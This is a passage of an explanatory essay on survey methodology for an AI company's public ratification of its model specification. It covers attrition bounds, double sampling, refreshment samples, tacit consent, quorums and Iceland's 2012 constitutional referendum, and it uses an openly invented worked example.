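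A single sample can still be unrepresentative by chance. The margin of error here is about seven percentage points, because each of the 60 people represents ten and each answer moves the estimate by one point. The company could report a majority, since the low end of the range is 57%, but it couldn't rule out 70%.

The 60 must be chosen at random. If the company pursued the people whose phone numbers it had, or stopped after the 60 easiest to persuade, those 60 would represent only people like themselves. Official surveys follow this rule on a large scale. NORC describes how the American Community Survey first used post and telephone, then sent interviewers to a random subsample of the households that had still not answered. *Sample Designs and Estimators for Multimode Surveys with Face-to-Face Data Collection* (2023) describes choosing a random set of areas and visiting all the non-respondents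 there to reduce travel.

### When only half of them reply

The company is unlikely to reach all 60. In the invented round, 150 of the 600 non-returners had no working contact details, so about 15 of the 60 would probably be unreachable. In the French panel, 48% of the lapsed members whom staff called went on to answer.

Suppose 30 of the 60 reply, and 20 of those endorse the draft. If the company treats them as typical of all 600, it gets:

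0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 66.7% = 72%

That figure is eight points too high because the 30 people who responded to the calls were more favourable than the 30 who did not. The follow-up therefore has the same nonresponse bias as the first round of replies, but in a smaller group.

*Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method for randomised experiments that also works here, which is to calculate worst-case bounds for the people who still do not answer. If none of the missing 30 would endorse the draft, 20 of the 60 would endorse it in total, and endorsement among all contributors would be 52%. If all 30 would, the total would be 50 of the 60, and endorsement among all contributors would be 82%.

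| Replies from non-returners | Lowest possible endorsement | Highest possible endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| None pursued | 32% | 92% |
| 30 of 60 pursued | 52% | 82% |
| 60 of 60 pursued | 64% | 64% |

These limits leave out sampling error. Including it would widen the middle row to roughly 45% and 87%, so the company couldn't quite claim a majority. Still, 30 replies have halved the distance between the limits, from 60 points to 30. The company would need replies from 300 of the 600 to achieve that with general reminders, because replies from half of a random 60 narrow the limits about as much, apart from sampling error, as replies from half of all 600.

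This is a reason to spend money on a few people, but the company has to plan for it by collecting a phone number or a second address in the first round and asking permission to use it. A company that recruits through a platform may only be able to send more messages and raise the payment.

### Adding newcomers

A refreshment sample is a group of new people who are recruited when a panel is questioned again and who answer the same questions as the returners. Because they haven't had a chance to drop out, researchers can use their answers to estimate what the second round would have shown without attrition.

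Suppose the company recruits 1,000 newcomers the same way it recruited its contributors and shows them the draft. 64% of the newcomers endorse it, compared with 80% of the contributors who returned. If contributors and newcomers come from the same population and contributing does not change people's opinions, attrition explains the 16-point gap.

Researchers often also want to know how opinions in the two rounds are related. The company might ask how many of those who agreed with the central principle in the first round would endorse the finished draft. It has these figures:

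| First-round opinion | Contributors | Returned and endorsed | Returned and did not endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 440 | 260 | 20 |
| Did not agree | 560 | 60 | 60 |

The newcomers suggest that about 640 of the 1,000 contributors would endorse the draft, but not how many of the 640 had agreed in the first round. The table alone allows anything from 260 to 420. According to *Raking for estimation and inference in panel models with nonignorable attrition* (2025), Keisuke Hirano and colleagues established the key result for this problem in 2001. They assumed that a person's earlier and current opinions both affect whether they return, but that the two effects simply add up. In one common form:

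log-odds of returning = a + b × earlier opinion + c × current opinion

Each opinion is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and a, b and c are numbers to estimate. Under this assumption, endorsing the draft multiplies a person's odds of returning by the same factor whatever they said in the first round. Only one solution fits both the table and the 640 endorsements. In that solution, endorsement multiplies the odds of returning by about 1.5, and about 403 of the 440 who had agreed would endorse the draft. The true number in the example is 400, so the assumption works well here, though it isn't exactly correct.

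If c is zero, returning depends only on the first-round answer, and the missing answers are missing at random given that answer. A company without newcomers has to assume this. *Testing selection on observables in parametric models with refreshment samples* (2026) shows how to test it with a refreshment sample. In the example, weighting by first-round opinion alone predicts 69% endorsement, five points above the newcomers' 64%. With 400 returners and 1,000 newcomers, however, this gap could be due to chance, so a test might fail to detect attrition that depends on people's opinion of the draft.

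### What newcomers can and cannot stand for

*Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (Deng et al., 2013) applied the additive model to a US election panel and tested it in simulations. The model helped to diagnose and correct attrition bias, but gave inaccurate results when its assumptions were wrong. For instance, people who had changed their minds in either direction might be especially reluctant to return. The effect of their later opinion on whether they returned would then depend on their earlier opinion, which the additive model assumes does not happen.

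The newcomers can also be a biased sample. Deng and colleagues knew of no published work that had corrected for opinion-related nonresponse in the first wave or among the newcomers. If people who distrust AI companies decline both the original invitation and the later one, comparing the two groups won't reveal their absence. A paid platform's membership may also have changed between the two recruitments.

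Contributing to a draft may change what people think of it, which is a more serious difficulty for a ratification round. Survey researchers call the effect of earlier questions on later answers panel conditioning. *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples* (2026) explains that researchers can use newcomers to measure attrition only if they assume there is no conditioning, and that measuring conditioning requires a corresponding assumption about attrition.

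Suppose taking part made contributors more favourable, so that 70% of them would endorse the draft but only 64% of newcomers do. The company would attribute the whole 16-point gap between 80% and 64% to attrition, although six of those points come from the experience of contributing. This effect, known as conditioning, is often a nuisance in ordinary panels about work or health, but it could be large in a ratification round because contributors may feel that the text is partly theirs.

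The company could measure this effect by asking a random fifth of its first-round recruits only for background information and leaving them out of the consultation. Later, it would show the draft to everyone. A difference between the two groups would reflect the effect of contributing, provided the same kinds of people dropped out of both groups. Double sampling avoids the problem because the nonrespondents who are followed up are contributors themselves.

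### Whether payment or pressure changes the answer

Someone who receives €20 from a company and then a third phone call may feel that it is polite to approve the draft, while others may resent being pressed. Kretschmer and Müller mention that some people could feel pressured by money sent in advance and question the organiser's legitimacy. Palat and colleagues warn that people may behave differently because they know they have been singled out for special treatment.

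None of these experiments asked people to approve a text written by the organisation that paid them, so they provide only indirect evidence about ratification. Décieux and colleagues found that people who had received €5 in advance skipped slightly more questions in the first wave than people promised €10, but the difference disappeared in the second wave, when both groups were promised the same amount. This suggests that the form of payment can affect how carefully people answer, or attract people who answer less carefully. The difference in skipped questions doesn't show whether the form of payment also affects how often people agree.

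To test whether payment changes people's answers, a company could promise everyone the same amount, then give a random half an unexpected bonus after they open the questionnaire but before they see the draft. Both halves would have decided to take part before learning of the bonus, so if nearly everybody then finished, a difference in endorsement would show the effect of the money on their answers. Comparing endorsement between contributors offered €5 and €20 would not isolate this effect, because the larger sum may attract different people.

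Double sampling is especially vulnerable to people endorsing the draft out of politeness. If four of the 28 people who disliked the draft said yes to end the calls, the pursued group would have 36 endorsements instead of 32, and the estimate for all contributors would rise from 64% to 68%. The French panel's staff phoned people only to remind them of an online questionnaire, so nobody had to give an opinion to the caller. A company could do the same, make clear that payment does not depend on the answer, and have an independent organisation collect the replies. Wagner and colleagues found no research on how the sponsor affects participation in later waves, so it is unknown whether an independent organisation's name would also bring more people back.

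## Whose endorsement a specification can claim

The invented company has 320 endorsements from 400 returners and wants to publish the result. The claim "80% endorse our principles" leaves out who the 80% are, and many readers would take it to mean 80% of the public. That reading is correct only if the returners' views are typical of all contributors, the contributors' views are typical of the population they came from, and that population's views are typical of everyone the model affects.

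### From returners to everyone affected

| Step | What it requires | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Returners to contributors | Non-returners think like returners with the same recorded characteristics | People who dislike the draft return less often than similar people who like it |
| Contributors to the population sampled | A record of whom the company invited and who declined | People with a particular view of AI decline the first invitation |
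| Population sampled to everyone affected | A reason to think that outsiders would agree, or that the population may decide for them | Whole groups never had a chance to take part, or hardly any of their members return |

Weighting the answers of contributors who return can correct for uneven return, unless the draft itself affects who comes back. If it does, the company has to either report limits on the share of all contributors who endorse the draft or get answers from a random sample of those who didn't return.

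To generalise from contributors to the country's adults, the company needs the recruitment record from the first round. The company invited 20,000 people, and 19,000 of them never contributed. Unless it makes assumptions about the people who did not answer, it can say only that support among the 20,000 is between 1.6% and 99.6%. Even if all 1,000 contributors had returned and 800 had endorsed the draft, the range would have narrowed only to between 4% and 99%.

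Pollsters estimate public opinion from panels with cumulative response rates of about 3%. They can defend those estimates because they know how they drew the sample and can compare the people they reached with the population. A company with no record of how it chose participants or who they were can't defend its estimates this way. It also has to assume that contributing to the draft did not change people's opinion of it.

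Recruitment can produce an unrepresentative group even when organisers start from a random sample. O'Flynn and Sood, in *What Would Dahl Say?*, examined 14 deliberative polls and found that roughly 75% of the people invited did not take part. Participation ranged from 92% in a Chinese poll to 4% in an Argentinian one. In a Greek poll, women's share of the participants was 23% lower than their share of the people originally surveyed. Prisoners, hospital patients and homeless people often had no chance of being invited.

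Generalizing from one country's adults to everyone a specification affects is only partly a statistical problem. Frazier (2026), in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, points out that these documents shape how billions of people interact with AI and also affect third parties, who may be harmed when a model helps a user. No national sample includes most of these people.

O'Flynn and Sood start from political theorist Robert Dahl's principle that a democratic process should include all adults bound by its decisions. They show that it can be hard to say who those adults are. A deliberative poll on school reform in Northern Ireland admitted only parents of school-aged children, which left out future parents and taxpayers who would share the cost. A company that consults only its users makes a similar choice.

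How much this matters depends on how much people differ. O'Flynn and Sood observe that if everybody held the same view, one person could represent them all. A national sample might therefore be an adequate guide to a clause on politeness but a poor one to a clause on religion. The ratification round can make the problem worse, because if a company recruits in ten countries and nearly all the participants who return to ratify live in two, it loses most of the variety that justified recruiting in ten.

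### Wording the claim

If the company has only the 400 replies and the first-round record of contributors' interest in politics, it might publish sentences like these.

| Sentence | Do the figures support it? |
|---|---|
| "Of the 400 contributors who replied, 320 (80%) endorsed the draft." | Yes |
| "32% of our contributors endorsed the draft, 8% did not, and 60% gave no answer." | Yes |
| "An estimated 70% of our contributors support the draft, if those who did not reply think like equally politically interested people who did." | Yes, as an estimate that depends on the assumption |
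| "Most of our contributors endorsed the draft." | No, because 320 is less than half of 1,000 |
| "Most people support the draft." | Not without the first round's recruitment record |

"70% of our contributors endorsed the draft" would be false even if the weighting were perfect, because endorsing is something people do, and only 320 contributors did it. The company can, however, estimate support among people who never replied, since support is an opinion.

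"Participants" is another word to avoid, because it could mean the 1,000 people in the first round or the 400 in the second. "Representative" is also best avoided unless the company states whom the returners represent and which characteristics it compared.

### Three ways for replies to be missing

An 80% endorsement rate can support different claims depending on which contributors did not return. Suppose three companies each have 1,000 contributors, and in each case 80% of those who return endorse the draft.

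| Situation | Returned | Endorsed | Possible support among all contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low return, no measured skew | 200 | 160 | 16% to 96% |
| High return, one group almost absent | 850 | 680 | 68% to 83% |
| Return linked to opinion of the draft | 200 | 160 | 16% to 96% |

In the low-return case, the returners match the contributors in age, education, interest in AI and first-round opinions. Weighting leaves the figure at 80%, which is a reasonable estimate of support among all contributors. Actual support would be below half only if fewer than 42.5% of the non-returners favoured the draft. The match on first-round opinions makes such a large gap between returners and non-returners less likely but doesn't rule it out.

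The company with 850 returners can say, without assuming anything about those who did not return, that most of its contributors support the draft. But suppose that 100 of its contributors belong to a religious minority and only two of them returned. If both endorsed the draft, support in that group could still be anywhere from 2% to 100%, so the company could not say that the draft has support across all its groups. Weighting would make each of the two respondents stand for 50 people.

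In the last case, 160 of the 500 supporters of the draft returned, compared with 40 of the 500 other contributors, so supporters were four times as likely to return. True support is 50%, but if the two sides have similar backgrounds and gave similar first-round answers, this company's records look the same as those of the company with low return and no measured skew. A company could tell which situation it is in only with new information, such as replies from a random sample of the non-returners.

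A high return rate therefore protects a claim about the majority better than it protects a claim about every group.

### Whether silence is consent

The company could instead argue that silence counts as consent. It sent the draft to its contributors and gave them a month to respond, and only 80 declined to endorse it. On that reading, 920 contributors, or 92%, consented. The company would then be reporting the upper limit from the worst-case calculation as its result.

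Silence can be a way of consenting. In an example by the philosopher A. John Simmons, a chairman tells a board that its next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so the board has agreed. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* lists Simmons's 1976 conditions for silence to count as consent. People must know that they are being asked to consent. They must have a definite, reasonable period to object, and know how to object and when the period ends. Objecting must be reasonably easy and must not have extremely harmful consequences.

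The company's argument therefore holds only if contributors received notice, could easily object, and understood that silence would count as assent.

Only 160 of the 600 silent contributors are known to have seen the request, so silence cannot be taken as consent for most of them. Even if all 160 are counted as consenting, adding them to the 320 endorsements gives 480, still less than half of the contributors.

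Somebody who once answered a company's questions about chatbots has no duty to open its later emails, so ignoring one is different from failing to listen at a board meeting. In *Unintentional Consent*, Edward argues that a board member who daydreams through the chairman's announcement may have consented anyway, because they could have listened and are responsible for not doing so. But a board member has a duty to pay attention at meetings.

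Before objecting, a contributor has to read several pages of principles and work out what they would mean in practice, even though submitting the objection takes only a few clicks. A contributor who thinks the company will ignore objections has little reason to make the effort.

The premise about understanding is probably the weakest. Silence has a clear meaning where people share a strong convention. *Representing Silence in Politics* (2020) gives the example of a wedding where the congregation hears "speak now or forever hold your peace". MEDLab's *Lazy consensus* describes a similar rule in open-source software projects, where a proposal passes unless somebody objects, and an objection leads to further discussion. Members of such a project know the rule, but people who ignore a questionnaire do not normally think they are agreeing to anything.

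*Representing Silence in Politics* also distinguishes silence that people choose from silence they fall into, for example because they believe nobody will listen. The Irish party Sinn Féin chooses silence when it wins seats in the British parliament and refuses to take them in protest. A contributor could likewise refuse to answer because she rejects the company's right to ask.

American class actions treat silence as consent on a large scale. A few people sue on behalf of many, and in the most common type the outcome binds everyone in the group unless they opt out. Bassett (2014), in *Class Action Silence*, lists five points at which notice can fail. The court may have no list of names and can only publish an advertisement. The letter may not arrive. The recipient may throw it away as junk mail, may not understand it, or may understand it and do nothing. One sample notice meant to be concise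 runs to eight pages.

The median opt-out rate in class actions is 0.1%. If silence showed agreement, 99.9% of members would support the typical class action, which is hard to believe. Bassett considers confusion a more sensible explanation. She also objects that courts count the same silence as consent to the lawsuit, to the court's authority and to the settlement. A company would do something similar if it counted one unanswered email as approval of all twenty clauses.

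Lawyers on both sides of a class action benefit when few people opt out, so neither side has much reason to make the notice effective. A company that counted silence as approval would also have little reason to get people to read its emails, since each unread one would count as approval.

Organ donation figures suggest that recorded consent can depend heavily on the default. Di Nucci's *Consent ain't anything* cites a comparison in which the highest consent rate among countries where people had to opt in was 27.5%, in the Netherlands. The lowest rate among countries where people were donors unless they opted out was 85.9%, in Sweden. Attitudes to donation may differ between countries, but probably not by enough to explain a threefold gap.

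Di Nucci nevertheless offers the best defence of the company's argument. He argues that the absence of dissent is enough for consent, without any action or attitude of approval, provided that people have adequate information and a real way to dissent. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, likewise argues that tacit consent, understood as the absence of active dissent, can be an important part of what makes political rule legitimate. If the company gives contributors clear notice, an easy way to object and a reason to expect that objections will matter, those who stay silent may have little ground to complain that it went ahead without them.

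But this defence concerns the procedure, and an endorsement share measures agreement. Di Nucci's examples include people who never read their phone company's new terms and have no opinion of them. They may have consented, but nobody would report that they endorse the terms. The company seeking ratification could accurately write, "We gave every contributor we could reach a month to object," but it could not add the silent contributors to its 320 endorsements.

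In a weaker version of the argument, silence is only provisional evidence of consent. In *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, Davis (2017) interprets the philosopher John Locke as treating tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that contrary evidence can overturn. The company could look for such evidence by following up with a random sample of 60 non-returners. In the invented example, 28 of the 60 would not endorse the draft, so the presumption would be wrong for almost half.

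Even express consent has limited reach. For Simmons, consent gives someone else a right to act where normally only the consenter is free to act. Contributors can agree to how a model treats them, but it is much less clear that they can agree on behalf of its other users. Frazier makes a related objection to the word "constitution", which he thinks presumes an authority the public has not granted to AI developers.

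### Participation and approval quorums

Referendums face the same difficulty, because many voters stay at home. Some countries therefore add a quorum, and *Referendums in Europe* describes two forms. A participation quorum makes the vote valid only if a certain percentage of registered voters take part. An approval quorum requires a certain percentage of all registered voters to vote in favour.

A company could fix such a rule before its ratification round. With 1,000 contributors, 400 replies and 320 endorsements, the results would be:

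| Rule | Needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of those who reply | 201 endorsements | Passes |
| Majority, with a 50% participation quorum | 500 replies | Fails |
| Majority, with a 40% approval quorum | 400 endorsements | Fails |
| Majority, with a 50% approval quorum | 500 endorsements | Fails |

A participation quorum can give opponents a reason not to reply. Suppose 450 contributors endorse the draft, 60 oppose it, and the quorum is 500 replies. If the opponents reply, the total is 510 and the draft passes easily. If they stay silent, the total is only 450 and the draft fails.

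Herrera and Mattozzi (2010), in *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda*, analyse this incentive with a model in which two campaigns, one for a reform and one against it, decide how much to spend on getting their own supporters to vote. Neither knows exactly how popular the reform is. One worked example gives these results:

| Participation quorum | Spending for the reform | Spending against it | Expected turnout | Chance that the reform passes |
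|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or below about 16% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 0.96 | 0 | 31% | 59% |
| 40% | 1.19 | 0 | 35% | 43% |
| Above about 49% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

With a 40% quorum, the opponents stop campaigning and hope that too few people will vote. Expected turnout falls to 35%, compared with 50% without a quorum. Herrera and Mattozzi call this the quorum paradox. To avoid it in this example, a government that wanted 40% turnout would have to set the quorum at only 12%.

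With a 25% quorum, the reform is more likely to pass than with no quorum, because its supporters can often reach that level by themselves and nobody is mobilising votes against the reform.

Real votes show the same problem. Oregon introduced a 50% participation quorum for local property tax measures in 1997. According to a study cited by Herrera and Mattozzi, 141 of 1,117 measures failed because of the quorum. Half of those would have passed if enough additional people had voted no.

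An approval quorum removes part of this incentive, because a vote against the draft never counts toward the required number of endorsements. *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums* concludes that approval quorums avoid drawbacks of participation quorums, which can block a reform that should pass or let through one that should not. Herrera and Mattozzi are less convinced that the two differ, and find that their analysis also applies to approval quorums. Under an approval quorum, opponents still have little reason to campaign if they expect the reform to miss the quorum without their help.

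Most ratification rounds have no rival campaigns, so this model's numbers don't apply to them. The company is the most likely campaigner. To reach either quorum, it could send extra reminders to the contributors who agreed with its central principle in the first round. To prevent this, it would have to commit in advance to treating all contributors alike.

An approval quorum also better supports a claim about contributors, because the number of express endorsements is the minimum number of supporters, even if the company assumes nothing about those who did not return. A draft that passes a 50% approval quorum therefore has the support of most contributors. A 50% participation quorum guarantees much less, because with 1,000 contributors, 500 replies and 251 endorsements would satisfy it.

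The drawback of an approval quorum is that it counts a contributor whose email address no longer works as a vote against. With 150 contributors unreachable, 500 endorsements would be 59% of everyone the company could contact. Germany's Weimar Republic had a similar rule. Referendums in 1926 and 1929 both failed, even though more than 93% of votes were in favour, because the constitution required a majority of all eligible voters.

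### Iceland's 2012 referendum

Iceland held a national referendum on a draft constitution that had begun with a public consultation. After the country's banks collapsed in 2008, the government wanted citizens to help rewrite the constitution. As Thorarensen recounts, 950 people selected at random met in November 2010 to discuss the values it should express. A council of 25 then wrote a draft and submitted it to parliament in July 2011. On 20 October 2012, voters answered six questions about the draft in an advisory referendum.

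Statistics Iceland (2013) puts turnout at 48.9%, compared with 75.3% in a referendum the year before. On the main question, Iceland's Ministry of the Interior's *Advertisement of the results of the referendum on 20 October 2012* (2012) gives 73,509 votes in favour and 36,302 against. The same 73,509 votes produce three different percentages:

| Group | Size | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who answered the question | 109,811 | 67% |
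| Voters who cast a valid ballot | 114,570 | 64% |
| Registered voters | 236,911 | 31% |

These are easy to mix up. A 2013 post on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, said that 67% of "the electorate" had supported the bill, but the correct figure is 31%.

People also disagreed about what the voters had endorsed. The ballot question was whether the council's proposals should "form the basis" of a new draft constitution. *Iceland's Constitutional Revision and the "New Constitution"*, on nordics.info, notes that voters were not asked to approve the bill directly. The strongest supporters still claimed that parliament had to adopt the proposals without changing their substance. Opponents blocked the bill in the spring of 2013, and parliament never passed it. Thorarensen attributes this partly to the attempt to keep elected politicians out of the drafting, the governing parties'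 slow reaction to the draft and the largest opposition party's resistance.

The 2012 referendum had no quorum. With a 50% participation quorum, it would have been invalid by about 2,500 ballots, and that many extra no votes would have made it valid without changing the outcome. Quartz reported that under a later plan for amending the constitution, at least 40% of eligible voters would have to approve a new text. With 67% in favour, that would require a turnout of about 60%. The 80% turnout that Quartz said the rule implied would be needed only if the vote were nearly tied. The 2012 referendum would have fallen about 21,000 yes votes short of the 40% threshold.

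Support varied widely by question. Of those who answered, 83% wanted natural resources that are not privately owned to become national property, but 57% wanted the constitution to mention a national church. About 12,000 people who cast valid ballots skipped the church question, so its supporters cast 51% of all valid ballots. A proposal to give votes equal weight across the country won 67%, but VoxEU reports that two of the three rural districts voted against it.

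A company's result would be open to similar disputes. Iceland's results were at least easy to check, because the authorities published the counts for every question.

### What to disclose

A company can let readers do the same by publishing its own counts. For the invented ratification round, the main entries would be:

| Item | Figures |
|---|---|
| First round | 20,000 invited, 1,000 contributed |
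| Ratification round | 850 reachable, 560 opened the request, 400 finished, 320 answered every clause |
| Return by interest in politics | 60% of the high-interest half, 20% of the low-interest half |
| Return by first-round opinion of the central principle | 64% of those who agreed, 21% of those who did not |
| Endorsement | 320 of 400 returners (80%), or 32% of all contributors |
| Limits without assumptions | 32% to 92% of all contributors |
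| Estimates | 70% after weighting by interest, 64% after also weighting by first-round opinion |

The return rate by earlier opinion is probably the most useful of these and the easiest to leave out. Contributors who had agreed with the central principle were three times as likely to return as those who had not, so readers can tell that the 80% endorsement figure is too high before they see any weighting. Return rates in the same round could still be even across age and sex.

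The company should also publish the text that contributors saw, the exact question, the payment, the number of reminders and who sent them. If it dropped or reworded clauses afterwards, the endorsement applies to the earlier version.

Results for each clause need their own counts. Suppose that 330 people answered a clause on political topics and 198 endorsed it. That is 60% of those who answered but only 20% of all contributors, and the share of all contributors who support it could be as high as 87% if everyone who didn't answer would have endorsed it. A reader who saw only the 80% for the whole document would not know that this clause was much less popular. Breaking the results down by group would also show whether the opposition came mainly from one group, although the company may have to combine very small groups to protect privacy.

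The company should choose which percentage to report as its main result, and set any quorum, before the replies arrive. The 320 endorsements are 80% of the people who returned, 57% of those who opened the request, 38% of those the company could reach and 32% of all contributors. If it chooses afterwards, it will be tempted to publish only the 80%.
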